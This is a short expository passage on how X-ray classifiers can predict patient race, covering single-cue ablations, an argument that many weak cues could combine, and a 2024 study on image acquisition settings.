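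They tested the obvious explanations one at a time. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses and breast density each reached 0.61. They also covered parts of the images and filtered out fine detail or broad shapes, but the networks could still identify race, in some cases from images so degraded that a person could not tell they were X-rays.

These results rule out each candidate as the whole explanation, but they don't rule out a combination of many weak cues. If the cues are independent and follow bell curves, about 23 cues with an AUC of 0.61 each would together reach 0.91, and about 70 would reach 0.99. A network with thousands of units could plausibly use that many. Removing one cue at a time would then change little, just as switching off one pair of units in the small network changed none of its normal answers.

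William Lotter (2024) examined whether networks that predict race from X-rays use differences in how hospitals take and process the images. When he varied settings such as contrast and field of view in existing images, the networks' predictions shifted. Technical differences between images therefore influence the predictions but may not fully account for them, so a hospital still can't tell from this result whether its own pneumonia network uses the same information.
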